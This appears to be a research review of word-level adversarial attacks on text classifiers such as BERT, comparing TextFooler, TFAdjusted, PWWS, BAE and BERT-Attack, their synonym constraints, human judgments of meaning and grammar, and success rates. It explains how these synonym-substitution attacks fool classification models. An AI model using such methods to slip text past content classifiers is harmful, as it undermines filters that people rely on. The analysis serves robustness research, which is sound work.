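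The cosine threshold makes a big difference to the candidate sets. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46° between two word vectors, and a cosine of 0.5 allows up to 60°. The genetic attack allowed only 29° or 41°, depending on how one reads its radius, and took at most eight neighbours.

The sentence check also differs from its description. According to the paper, it uses the cosine between the two sentence vectors. A user on GitHub, where the researchers published their code, noticed that the program computes 1 minus the angle instead. The reply was that this part came from the official code for the sentence encoder. TextAttack's comments add that the program forgets to divide the angle by π, which would have put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the two versions demand very different things:

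- without the division: 1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ is at most 0.5 radians, or 29°, and the cosine is at least 0.88
- with the division: 1 − θ/π ≥ 0.5, so θ is at most 90°, and the cosine is at least 0

The error therefore made the check much stricter, since the same threshold on the correct scale would have rejected almost nothing.

However, TextAttack's settings compare only a window of 15 words and skip the check for shorter texts. The 12-word review would go unchecked, as would most SNLI sentences, where the part open to attack averages eight words. The original program probably skipped them too. In the paper's results for BERT on SNLI, the average similarity between original and altered sentences is only 0.45, which is below the threshold whether the number is a cosine or 1 minus an angle.

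The paper's text describes comparing each candidate sentence with the original, but its pseudocode compares it with the current sentence, which may already contain several replacements. TextAttack also uses the current sentence. Each replacement can therefore pass the threshold while together they move the text further from the original than the threshold would allow in one step.

One more difference seems harmless. The released program measures a word's importance by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word instead of deleting it. Jin, Jin and colleagues used the same method in *TextFool*, an earlier draft of the paper. When a user asked about this on GitHub, the reply was that both methods had been tried and the difference between them was "not obvious".

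### What the part-of-speech filter compares

A part-of-speech filter needs a tagger, a program that assigns a word class to every word in a text. TextAttack's filter, adapted from TextFooler's code, runs the tagger on the original word with up to four words before it and three after. Then it swaps in the replacement and runs the tagger again. If the two words get the same tag, the replacement passes. By default, the surrounding words come from the original text, so the filter ignores changes the attack has already made nearby.

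The effect of the same-part-of-speech rule depends on how fine the tags are. The widely used Penn tagset for English has separate tags for singular nouns (NN) and plural nouns (NNS), and for "good", "better" and "best". TextAttack's filter uses a coarser "universal" set. In a conversion table from the University of Arizona, NN and NNS both become NOUN, and the three adjective tags all become ADJ. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, the guide to a closely related set, explains that such tags mark only the core word classes and that other grammatical properties need separate labels.

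"Film" and "films" are both tagged NOUN, and "grate" and "grates" are both tagged VERB. The filter has no information about number, person or tense, which agreement depends on. This is how a filtered attack could produce the many plurals after "a" that Morris and colleagues found with their grammar checker.

The released code is looser still. In code that a user quoted on GitHub, a replacement passes if it has the same tag as the original or if one of the two is a noun and the other a verb. The paper doesn't mention this exception, which TextAttack copies. The developer who replied to the user had not had time to design a finer rule during the experiments and did not want to lose good candidates, such as an "-ing" verb form that can sometimes replace a noun.

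The paper's own examples and the released outputs contain several swaps that such a filter lets through:

| Original | Altered | Classes | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| faces are very expressive | face are very affective | noun, noun | number |
| A man with headphones is biking | A man with headphones is motorcycle | verb, noun | wrong class |
| One man shows the ransom money | One man testify the ransom money | verb, verb | verb form and meaning |
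| is just unthinkable | is just imaginable | adjective, adjective | opposite meaning |

(The classes in the "faces" row are those of "faces" and "face".)

Jin and colleagues explain the "motorcycle" error by noting that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb, which suggests that the tagger made a mistake. But the code's noun–verb exception would have allowed the swap even with a perfect tagger. The same exception may explain how "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". "Grating" is an adjective there, so a correct tag would probably have blocked the swap, but the exception would have allowed "grates" if the tagger had labeled "grating" as either a noun or a verb.

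Taggers also use context to guess a word's class, so the filter can let through a word of the wrong class. In one of the paper's tests, the attack changed "very expressive" to "very diction". "Diction" is a noun, and the exception doesn't cover adjectives. The tagger probably labelled it an adjective because it came after "very".

The "unthinkable" swap is a different kind of failure. A user found it on GitHub among the released outputs for BERT and objected that the attack counted it as a success, although the new sentence is more positive. No part-of-speech rule, however fine its tags, could have caught it, because most antonyms belong to the same word class.

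### Frozen words and finer tags

The attack cannot change words on its stop-word list. This prevents some errors, but it also stops the attack from fixing grammatical errors that its substitutions cause. The list, which TextAttack reproduces from the released code, includes "a", "an", "is", "are", "was" and "were". After changing "faces are" to "face are", the attack cannot change "are" to "is". It also cannot change "a" to "an" before a new word that starts with a vowel.

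The list also omits "do", "does", "has" and "have", although it includes "don't" and "doesn't". "Do" and "does" are both verbs, so the filter accepts one in place of the other. This is probably where phrases like "they does" come from.

Comparing the finer tags would stop "faces" from becoming "face" and "shows" from becoming "testify". But it would also stop "film" from becoming "films" in "Skip the film", where the plural is grammatical. It would still allow "a good film" to become "a excellent film", because "good" and "excellent" have the same tag in both sets. Whether a form is right depends on the words around it, so a rule that compares only the old word with the new one will always reject some good swaps and accept some bad ones.

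### Results on BERT

The strongest model that Jin and colleagues attacked was a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, and the results are now of historical interest. They tested 1,000 texts from each collection. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and AG contains short news items. The Fake task is to tell real news articles from fake ones. The last column is the number of queries divided by the average text length.

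| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 | 8.3 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 5.3 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 | 5.4 |
| AG | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 8.3 |
| Fake | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 5.0 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 | 7.5 |

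On MR, the attack made 87% of BERT's correct answers wrong. Older models did worse. The accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB reviews fell from 89.2% to 0.0% after the attack changed 3.5% of the words.

Jin and colleagues report that the attack needs between two and eight queries per word of text across all their models. Ranking the words takes one query per word, plus one for the unaltered text. An average IMDB review takes 1,134 queries, of which 216 are for ranking and the rest are for trying candidate replacements. Longer texts need fewer queries per word because the attack usually succeeds before it has tried most of the ranked words.

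According to the paper, the attack changed ten words or fewer in each IMDB review. This seems inconsistent with the table, since 6.1% of 215 words is about 13.

TextFooler also looks better than the genetic attack in the paper's comparison, but the numbers come from different experiments. On IMDB, TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time against an LSTM and changed 5.1% of the words, compared with a reported 97.0% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. On SNLI, the success rates were 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack. Unlike the genetic attack, TextFooler could aim for any wrong label on SNLI, had no limit on the number of changed words, and chose from larger candidate sets. The paper's earlier draft called this an "indirect comparison", which is fairer. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic search performed slightly better.

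The altered texts mostly fool only the model they were made for. Of the IMDB reviews that fooled one model, the other two still classified between 75% and 90% correctly. For SNLI the figure was between 49% and 68%. Retraining BERT with altered texts added to its training data helped a little, raising its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

### Taking out the ranking and the sentence check

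To measure how much the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues had the attack replace words in random order. BERT's accuracy on MR then fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the ranked attack. On AG it was 80.8% instead of 12.5%, and on SNLI 59.2% instead of 4.0%.

The random version could change only the same share of words as the ranked version, about three in an average MR sentence. So the test shows that a few words largely determine the model's decision and that deletion identifies them. It doesn't show that a random-order attack would fail without this limit. Such an attack might well succeed if it could keep changing words until the label flipped, but it would replace much of the text.

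Removing the sentence check makes the attack stronger. Each pair of figures gives the result with the check first, then without it.

| | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | 11.5% / 6.2% | 13.6% / 11.2% | 4.0% / 3.6% |
| Words changed | 16.7% / 14.8% | 6.1% / 4.0% | 18.5% / 18.3% |
| Queries | 166 / 131 | 1,134 / 884 | 60 / 57 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.45 / 0.44 |

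Without the part-of-speech check, the attack needs fewer changes and fewer queries because it can use words that affect the target model's prediction more, though these are often worse synonyms. "Melrose place" became "melrose spot" with the check and "melrose mise" without it. In another sentence, the version without the check made only one change, which produced "very diction", while the version with the check produced "face are very affective". The sentence encoder rejected a nonsensical word but accepted an agreement error.

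Removing the check makes almost no difference on SNLI. In the 2019 preprint of the paper, Jin and colleagues attribute the small drop in similarity to the encoder, which they describe as less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. If their program skips the check on short texts, as TextAttack's version does, a simpler explanation is that most of these sentences were never checked.

They did not run the attack without the part-of-speech filter, so how many errors it prevents is unknown.

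### What the human judges were asked

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 altered MR sentences and 100 altered SNLI sentences. The MR sentences came from the attack on the LSTM, so nobody rated the ones that lowered BERT's accuracy to 11.5%. Two native English speakers completed each task after passing a trial batch.

The judges rated the grammar of original and altered sentences, shuffled together, on a scale from 1 to 5. On MR, the originals scored 4.22 and the altered sentences 4.01; on SNLI, they scored 4.50 and 4.27. The gaps are small, but the scale seems unsteady. In the earlier draft, Jin and colleagues reported 3.31 for the altered MR sentences and 3.91 for SNLI, although the attack's success rates on the two models were the same in both versions. The two MR scores for altered text differ by 0.70, more than three times the published gap between original and altered text.

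The judges also classified the sentences, again from a shuffled mix. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. Some of the disagreement may come from the judges, since people don't always agree on such labels even for unaltered text. But in some cases the attack surely changed the correct label. Jin and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says a kid is running. If the attack changes "a kid" to "a girl", a picture caption that mentions only a kid no longer implies the sentence.

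Finally, the judges compared each altered sentence with its original and rated it similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. With these ratings scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, the averages were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

The paper's table appears to swap an original movie review with its adversarial version. The paper praises "the big metaphorical wave" as a smooth result of sensible substitution. But the sentence containing that phrase also mentions facing "your fears", while the supposed original has "face your scares" and "cuts to the knot", which a reviewer is unlikely to have written. If the versions were swapped, the reviewer wrote the phrase the paper praises, and the attack produced "face your scares".

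Morris and colleagues object that the grammar question did not clearly ask whether the changes had introduced errors. They would show judges both versions together and ask that directly. Their objection to questions about similarity also applies to TextFooler's evaluation. When they asked new judges whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, the answers were much less favourable.

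## TFAdjusted and stricter tests of meaning and grammar

Morris and colleagues asked new judges whether TextFooler and the genetic attack preserve meaning. They then gave TextFooler limits strict enough to satisfy these judges, and the resulting attack, TFAdjusted, rarely fooled BERT.

### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

In one review, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". A judge could reasonably call the two versions similar, even though the second is no longer a complaint. Morris and colleagues think synonym attacks score too well on the ready-made similarity questionnaire from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for hiring people to do small online tasks.

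The researchers showed judges the original and altered versions of each text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers required an average of at least 4. Ten people judged each text, with 100 texts for each combination of attack and collection.

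TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well short of 4. The difference is hard to interpret because TextFooler was attacking BERT and the genetic attack an LSTM. The judges also often disagreed, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer on average.

Other judges saw a shuffled mix of original film-review sentences and TextFooler's versions, and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They correctly identified 57% of the altered sentences and wrongly marked 19% of the originals as altered, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%.

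### Errors that fluent writers rarely make

For grammar, Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, a free checker with thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. Seven kinds of error became more than ten times as common across the 3,115 texts:

| Error | Example from an altered text | Before | After |
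|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "can't" or "did" | i can't compares | 25 | 328 |
| "A" or "an" before a plural | a grates, lanky flick | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | want to knew | 2 | 123 |
| "-ing" form without "are" or "were" | we wanting | 3 | 112 |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | they does | 7 | 78 |
| Noun straight after a pronoun | it game | 6 | 73 |
| No verb after "can" | we can appreciative it | 4 | 46 |

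Together, these errors rose from 67 to 1,054. Most are agreement errors. In the last two rows, the new word is the wrong part of speech. Those errors could come from the genetic attack, which has no part-of-speech filter, or from the gaps in TextFooler's filter.

The genetic attack introduced errors less often even without a filter. Its language model may have helped, as may its smaller candidate sets.

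### How TFAdjusted works

TFAdjusted keeps TextFooler's search but tightens the constraints in three ways.

Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the words' counter-fitted vectors and set the minimum similarity at 0.9. This allows an angle of up to 26° between the two vectors, compared with 60° in TextFooler.

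With the word-similarity limit in place, the researchers ran the attack at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people judge 100 results from each. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. TFAdjusted compares sentences using vectors from a version of BERT trained for that purpose, while TextFooler uses a different encoder, so their sentence thresholds are not directly comparable.

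*Grammar.* LanguageTool checks each replacement during the search, and the attack rejects any that introduces an error.

TFAdjusted's altered texts were clearly better. They scored 4.06 for meaning on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. Judges could tell real sentences from altered ones only 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LanguageTool found no new errors, but the attack had already used it as a filter, and people notice errors that it misses. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a later survey covering nine attacks. Participants reported new errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

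### Which limit stops the attack

The table gives attack success rates on BERT in per cent. The last three rows show TFAdjusted with one constraint removed. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| No grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
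| No sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| No word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

The word threshold does more to stop the attack than any other constraint. Removing it restores more than half of the lost success on every dataset, and all of it on IMDB. So TextFooler's high success rate depended largely on replacement words that were not close synonyms.

Removing the grammar check from TFAdjusted raises its success rate by less than two percentage points, so requiring correct grammar barely lowers success once replacements must be close in meaning. Morris and colleagues measured this by removing one constraint at a time from TFAdjusted. They did not add LanguageTool alone to the original TextFooler, where it would have had many more errors to reject and might have lowered success more.

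They also printed ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded in nine of them and TFAdjusted in one. Where TFAdjusted succeeded, it changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", while TextFooler changed them to "clever smithereens". BERT's confidence in its original answer for that review was only 60.8%.

The stricter TFAdjusted also produces fewer examples for retraining. From 9,595 training sentences, it made 825 successful examples, compared with TextFooler's 7,382. Adding TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither made BERT significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported a small gain from retraining, but Morris and colleagues found that results varied a lot between training runs and suspect that the earlier gain came from a single lucky run.

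### Equal constraints, different searches

Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler's higher reported success came from its search or its looser constraints. They ran both search methods on BERT with 1,000 MR sentences, first under TextFooler's constraints and then under TFAdjusted's.

| Constraints | Search | Success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
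| TextFooler | genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better each time, so TextFooler's advantage had come from its looser constraints. Changing the search moved the success rate by at most four points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. Under the strict constraints, the genetic search needed over 160 times as many queries for its small gain.

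(The paper gives TextFooler's success rate on MR as 86.6% in one place and 91.1% in another, without explaining the difference.)

Genetic search may not be the best use of those extra queries. In *Searching for a Search Method*, the same research group compared it with beam search, which keeps the best few texts at each step. When beam search kept eight texts, genetic search used more queries in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

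### Evidence that BERT is fairly robust

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) go further and estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve meaning.

People rated replacements from four attacks: TextFooler; PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet; and BERT-Attack and BAE, which take candidates from a masked language model. For each attack, they saw 100 single replacements with some surrounding text and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the meaning survived. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 3% of BAE's scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree".

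The estimate for whole texts comes from a calculation:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of single replacements that people accept. With q = 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. The average over TextFooler's attacks is about 4%.

The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think the result is still too high, because readers become less forgiving as changes add up. But it could also be too low if good replacements cluster in certain texts. Suppose people accept 48% of replacements in half the texts and none in the other half. The average is still 24%, but the chance that two replacements in the same text are both good is 11.5%, twice what the formula gives.

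Hauser and colleagues' experiments with intermediate thresholds are stronger evidence. They stopped TextFooler's text from drifting by comparing each new sentence with the original instead of the previous version. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, in per cent, for news items and short Yelp reviews.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
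| 0.5 | none | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5 | 11.1 |

The released version succeeded on 85.0% of news items and 90.5% of Yelp reviews. The second row keeps the same thresholds but prevents drift, and that change alone cut success to 25.0% and 49.2%. BERT therefore resists most attacks under limits much looser than TFAdjusted's, although 42.6% on Yelp is still a lot of errors.

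TextFooler succeeds partly because it substitutes words that the model rarely saw in training. In the news training data, the median word it replaced appeared 736 times and the median replacement 18 times. When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with randomly substituted neighbours, TextFooler's success rate fell to 52.4% on news and 29.8% on Yelp.

### Evidence that the limits are too strict

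Hauser and colleagues nevertheless object to the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98. Morris and colleagues had set them at the scores where the average judge agreed that the meaning was preserved, but people also accepted some replacements with lower scores. One of the ten printed attempts looks like such a case. TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which changed BERT's prediction from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive. The new phrase means nearly the same thing, but TFAdjusted found no successful attack on that review.

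Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, ran both attacks on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. Five annotators with advanced English rated from 1 to 4 whether the original and altered texts had similar meanings, and an average of 2.5 was enough to pass. On film-review sentences, TextFooler succeeded 96.4% of the time, or 41.5% if only texts that passed count as successes. TFAdjusted, using the same sentence encoder as TextFooler, succeeded 0.3% of the time. By this standard, its strict limits ruled out almost all of the valid attacks.

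The standard is lenient, however, and it relies on the kind of similarity question that Morris and colleagues criticize.

Herel and colleagues blame the sentence encoder. It gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 to "This movie is so tasty". Any threshold that rejects "bad" therefore also rejects "tasty", so excluding opposites also excludes usable words. They built another encoder from classifiers trained on labelled texts, and it gives 0.63 for "bad" and 0.95 for "tasty". With this encoder, TFAdjusted's success on the film sentences rose to 12.6%, or 11.8% counting only texts that passed. Some of the classifiers were trained to recognize sentiment, which may have helped on reviews, but the new encoder also gave better results on offensive and hateful tweets.

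So the strict limits do discard valid attacks, but even the better encoder leaves TFAdjusted far below TextFooler's advertised success rate.

### Same meaning or same label?

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested whether valid attacks are feasible by having people carry them out. The 43 participants changed single words in 170 film reviews and saw how RoBERTa responded to each version. They were told to preserve meaning and grammar. They fooled the model on 48.8% of the reviews, using an average of only 10.9 queries. But other people judged that only 58% of the successful texts still had the original sentiment.

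TextFooler fooled the model on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of its successful texts kept their sentiment. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that TextFooler's texts usually kept their original label. The 378 participants in their survey, which used texts of up to 50 words, correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they scored TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning and suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of its texts.

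Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, had people judge meaning again. When they counted only valid texts, TextFooler's success rate fell from 98.8% to 17.8%, and BAE's fell from 99.6% to 11.7%. Ratings by OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave similar rates, 20.0% and 13.3%, so researchers may be able to do much of this checking without hiring judges.

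The share of TextFooler's successes that count as valid therefore depends heavily on the test:

| Study | Test of validity | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | sentiment unchanged | 93% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | readers give the correct label | 86% |
| Herel and colleagues | similar meaning | 43% on film sentences, 8% on Yelp |
| Zhou and colleagues | meaning preserved | 18% |
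| Hauser and colleagues | every replacement acceptable | about 4% (estimate) |

The studies used different texts and victim models, but the gap between the label tests and the meaning tests is too large to be an accident. A negative review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. If readers still give such a text the original label, the model has made a real mistake on oddly worded text. That is poor evidence that close synonyms fool the model, and BERT does seem fairly robust to them.

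There is less evidence on newer models. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on decision-making models, reports that classic edits such as synonym substitution barely affect Jev, the model it tests. *CluCERT* (2025), a paper on defending large language models, gives an example in which a minimal synonym swap still flips a model's sentiment prediction, but one example can't show how often this happens.

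## How many proposed replacements are really synonyms

Hauser and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's replacement words preserved the meaning, and the people rejected most of them. Part of the problem is that the candidates are neighbouring word vectors, which are chosen without regard to the sense or grammatical form that a sentence needs. Other attacks take their candidates from dictionaries or language models, which can fit both better. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked candidates from several sources against a dictionary and found that very few were synonyms in the sense that the sentence needed.

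### Synonyms from WordNet

WordNet sorts words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, an attack that pools all the sets a word belongs to and picks the synonym that most lowers the victim model's score for the correct label. In one film review, it changed "funny as hell" to "laughable as hell", which switched an LSTM's label from positive to negative. The two words share a sense, but "laughable" is usually an insult when applied to a film.

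PWWS uses a different rule for names. It replaces a name with the most frequent name of the same type in texts that have a different label, so one place name replaces another. Numbers seem to count as names too. In one negative review, the attack replaced the reviewer's score of "1/10" with "7". The reviewer still advises against watching the film in the rest of the review, but "7" is not a synonym for "1/10".

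A dictionary excludes antonyms and unrelated words, which vector neighbourhoods can't guarantee. But pooling all of a word's senses discards the most useful information in WordNet, the grouping of synonyms by sense. When Ren and colleagues picked WordNet synonyms at random as a baseline, "a small love story" became "a belittled honey taradiddle", although "taradiddle" is a synonym of "story" only in the sense of a fib.

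WordNet is still used as a source of synonyms. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) takes synonyms from it, as PWWS does, and substitutes them for words that an explanation tool has marked as important.

### Shared units of meaning in HowNet

HowNet is a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes, which are meant to be the smallest units of meaning. It assigns sememes to each sense of a word. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) lets one word replace another if they have the same part of speech and at least one sense of each has the same sememes.

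This gives far more candidates. On three collections of texts, HowNet supplied 11 to 14 per word on average, while WordNet and the genetic attack's filtered vector neighbours each supplied between three and four. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", the three sources offered:

- vectors: tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake
- WordNet: nothing
- HowNet: cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, break, cake, pizza, chocolate and 55 more

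"Shoemaker" is probably there because "cobbler" means both a fruit pie and a person who mends shoes, so counter-fitting pulls its vector towards synonyms of both meanings. The HowNet candidates are mostly foods, and Zang and colleagues consider many of them appropriate. Substituting them would rarely change whether a film review is positive, but some, such as ham, are not kinds of pie.

Zang and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of altered sentences from film reviews. Among the successful attacks on BERT, 72.0% of those using HowNet kept the original sentiment, compared with 66.5% for a WordNet attack based on PWWS and 74.5% for the genetic attack. These differences are not statistically significant. For unaltered sentences, the judges agreed with the correct label 90.0% of the time.

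The researchers then loosened the genetic attack's limits, which raised its success rate from 66.2% to 83.5% but lowered the share of successful examples that kept their sentiment to 56.5%. The HowNet attack succeeded 91.2% of the time without such a loss, so HowNet seems a better source of extra candidates than a wider radius around a word's vector. Some of the gap in success comes from the attacks' different search methods.

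### Words that a language model predicts

With a masked language model such as BERT, the candidates for a word depend on the sentence around it. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses this by masking the word to be replaced and taking BERT's 50 most likely predictions. For "The restaurant service was poor", Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that a list of synonyms might supply "broke" for "poor", while a replacement chosen to fit the context would be "terrible".

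BERT's predictions for a hidden word also tend to have the right grammatical form, because BERT learned from text in which verbs mostly agree with their subjects. But the opposite of the hidden word may fit the gap just as well, so BAE also filters candidates by part of speech and requires a minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences.

BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, *BERT-ATTACK*, 2020) leaves the original word visible to BERT when generating replacements. Li and colleagues explain that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. If "cat" is visible, BERT's predictions for that position favour "cat" and similar words. Leaving the word visible is known as reconstruction, and hiding it is known as infilling. Reconstruction also takes less computation, since one pass through BERT gives candidates for every position in the text.

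(Chiang and Lee attach the two labels the other way round, calling BERT-Attack the infilling attack and BAE the reconstruction one. Their counts of candidates are unaffected, because they ran both methods themselves.)

Reconstruction still produces some antonyms and irrelevant words, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. BERT-Attack removes the antonyms with a dictionary, but only when the victim model classifies sentiment. In one altered review, "i highly recommend it" became "i inordinately recommend it", which is grammatical but odd. Human judges correctly labeled 90% of the original sentence pairs but only 70% of the altered ones.

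Using the context to choose replacements makes the text more fluent. On one dataset, judges rated BAE's replacements 3.91 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.17 for TextFooler's and 4.26 for unaltered text. But a word that fits the sentence can easily change its meaning. In Hauser and colleagues' study, people accepted far fewer of BAE's replacements than of TextFooler's as preserving the meaning.

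### Three-quarters of PWWS's swaps used the wrong sense

"Recommend" has at least two senses in WordNet. One is to express a good opinion of something, and its only synonym is "commend". Another is to push for something, and its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". In a film review that reads "I highly recommend it", only "commend" keeps the meaning. PWWS treats all three as candidates and may choose "urge" if that most reduces the victim model's confidence in the correct label.

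To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier trained on the short news items of AG News. The texts came from a public benchmark built with the TextAttack library. TextAttack's version of PWWS leaves stop words alone and changes no word twice, but has no test of meaning or grammar. The attack had swapped 26,600 words:

- 20.2% became a synonym in the sense that the sentence used
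- 75.4% became a synonym in some other sense
- 3.8% became another form of the same word or a close relative, as when "recommend" becomes "recommends" or "recommendation"

The first and last texts in the benchmark contain examples of the 75.4%. "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and in a sentence about a scientist analysing a politician's blood, "blood" became "lineage". "A company founded by" became "amp company founded by", presumably because "a" can stand for ampere.

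The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a program chose the sense of each word, and any mistake could put a swap in the wrong group. An appendix to the paper also gives different figures for the same attack, with 16.2% in the right sense and 73.2% in a wrong one. In both sets of figures, wrong senses outnumber right ones by more than three to one.

PWWS looked much better in its own paper, where six workers rated how likely it was that a machine had altered each text. On one set of film reviews, the altered versions scored 2.50 out of 5 and the originals 1.80. But PWWS changed less than 4% of the words in those reviews. On AG News it changed 17.6%, so readers have far more changes to notice.

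### Thirty candidates and hardly any synonyms

Chiang and Lee also examined the candidate replacements available to an attack. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and drew 30 candidates for each from three sources. The table shows the average make-up of the 30.

| | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT infilling | BERT reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
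| Synonyms, other sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other forms of the word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Everything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Even the best source, counter-fitted vectors, supplies a synonym in the right sense for fewer than one word in four. BERT supplies very few such synonyms when the word is hidden, and leaving the word visible helps, as Li and colleagues expected.

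The "everything else" row contains some strange words. For the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", the vector neighbours of "team" included "squad" but also "computers", "appliance" and "chore". For "private", BERT infilling proposed "google", "ukrainian" and "baltimore".

Real attacks apply further limits to such lists. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, warn that too many neighbours or too wide a radius brings in words that are not close synonyms, so they use at most ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5. The mix of replacements in the altered texts may therefore differ from the mix in the 30 unfiltered candidates. Chiang and Lee counted the replacements in the altered texts too. The figures are percentages of all the words that each attack swapped on AG News with BERT as the victim.

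| Attack | Right sense | Other sense | Other form | Antonym | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.2 | 73.2 | 3.9 | 0 | 6.7 |
| TextFooler | 0.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0 | 90.9 |
| BAE | 0.9 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 89.4 |
| TFAdjusted | 4.3 | 9.6 | 43.2 | 0 | 42.9 |

TextFooler's and BAE's filters barely change the share of replacements that are synonyms. About nine in ten of the swaps these attacks make have no WordNet relation to the original word.

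### Is WordNet too strict a standard?

One could object that WordNet defines synonyms narrowly. It has none for "pie", and it would not count "announces" as a synonym of "sets", although BERT reconstruction proposed that replacement and "Second Private Team Announces Launch Date" is a good headline.

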